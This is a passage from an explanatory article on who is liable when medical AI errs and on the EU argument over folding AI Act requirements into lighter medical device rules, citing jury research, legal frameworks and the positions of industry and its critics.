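### Who is liable for harm

A patient harmed after an AI error might sue the clinician, the hospital or the maker. Clinicians are generally liable if they failed to act as a reasonably careful colleague would have, and having followed the software's advice is unlikely to be a complete defence. Disagreeing with the software is also legally risky. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it as well. Fear of such verdicts could push radiologists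 to follow flags they believe are wrong, which would lead to unnecessary tests and make the AI's errors harder to spot.

Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and they can also be at fault themselves, for example if they installed a product without testing it or ignored a warning. Monitoring records could help a hospital show that it took care, but they could also be used to prove that it knew about a problem and did nothing. A manager worried about liability may therefore prefer not to monitor. Legal protection for safety reports gives managers less reason to avoid monitoring.

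Makers are liable for defective products, but the patient has to find the defect. In the US, federal law blocks many claims about devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. It generally doesn't block claims about devices cleared for their similarity to an earlier device, as nearly all AI devices are. A new EU directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Patients won't have to prove negligence, and makers will be liable for defects introduced by updates they control. A court can presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

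An international treaty requires airlines to compensate passengers injured in an accident on an international flight for proven losses up to roughly $200,000 each, whoever was at fault. The airline can then try to recover the money from the aircraft maker or a software supplier. Patients have no equivalent protection, so a person harmed by an AI error may spend years establishing whether the doctor, the hospital or the software was to blame.

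### The argument over lighter rules

The next change to EU law may affect medical AI more than the Omnibus did. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to simplify device rules, after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for its version of the reform. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements found in both the AI Act and device law, and have the Commission write AI rules for devices instead. Some updates would also no longer trigger a complete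 reassessment. The full Parliament is due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with member governments.

Industry argues that two sets of checks cost money without making anyone safer. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already show that it works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. A second assessment of the AI would repeat much of this, and the expense falls hardest on small companies. Delay can also harm patients, particularly where there are too few radiologists to read every scan on time.

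Opponents reply that the two laws don't cover the same risks. The Omnibus states that the AI Act adds protection against bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks, and it already lets the Commission waive requirements where product law gives equal protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised an earlier attempt to move these duties into device law as a "structural weakening of safeguards", because the replacement rules would come later, with no guarantee of when or how much they would cover. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, which MedTech Europe's members pay for.

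Industry is probably right about duplicated paperwork, and a single assessment covering everything would be better than two. It is harder to answer the objection that fewer checks before sale would leave more to monitoring afterwards, which can be slow. A hospital that screens 20,000 people a year could need almost three years to confirm a serious fall in sensitivity. Lighter rules would be easier to defend if makers and hospitals first had to pool their results nationally.

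The Omnibus contains a workable model for the transition. It moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements but obliged the Commission to put equivalent rules into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the member governments could set a similar deadline for medical devices and keep the AI Act's requirements in force until the replacements apply.
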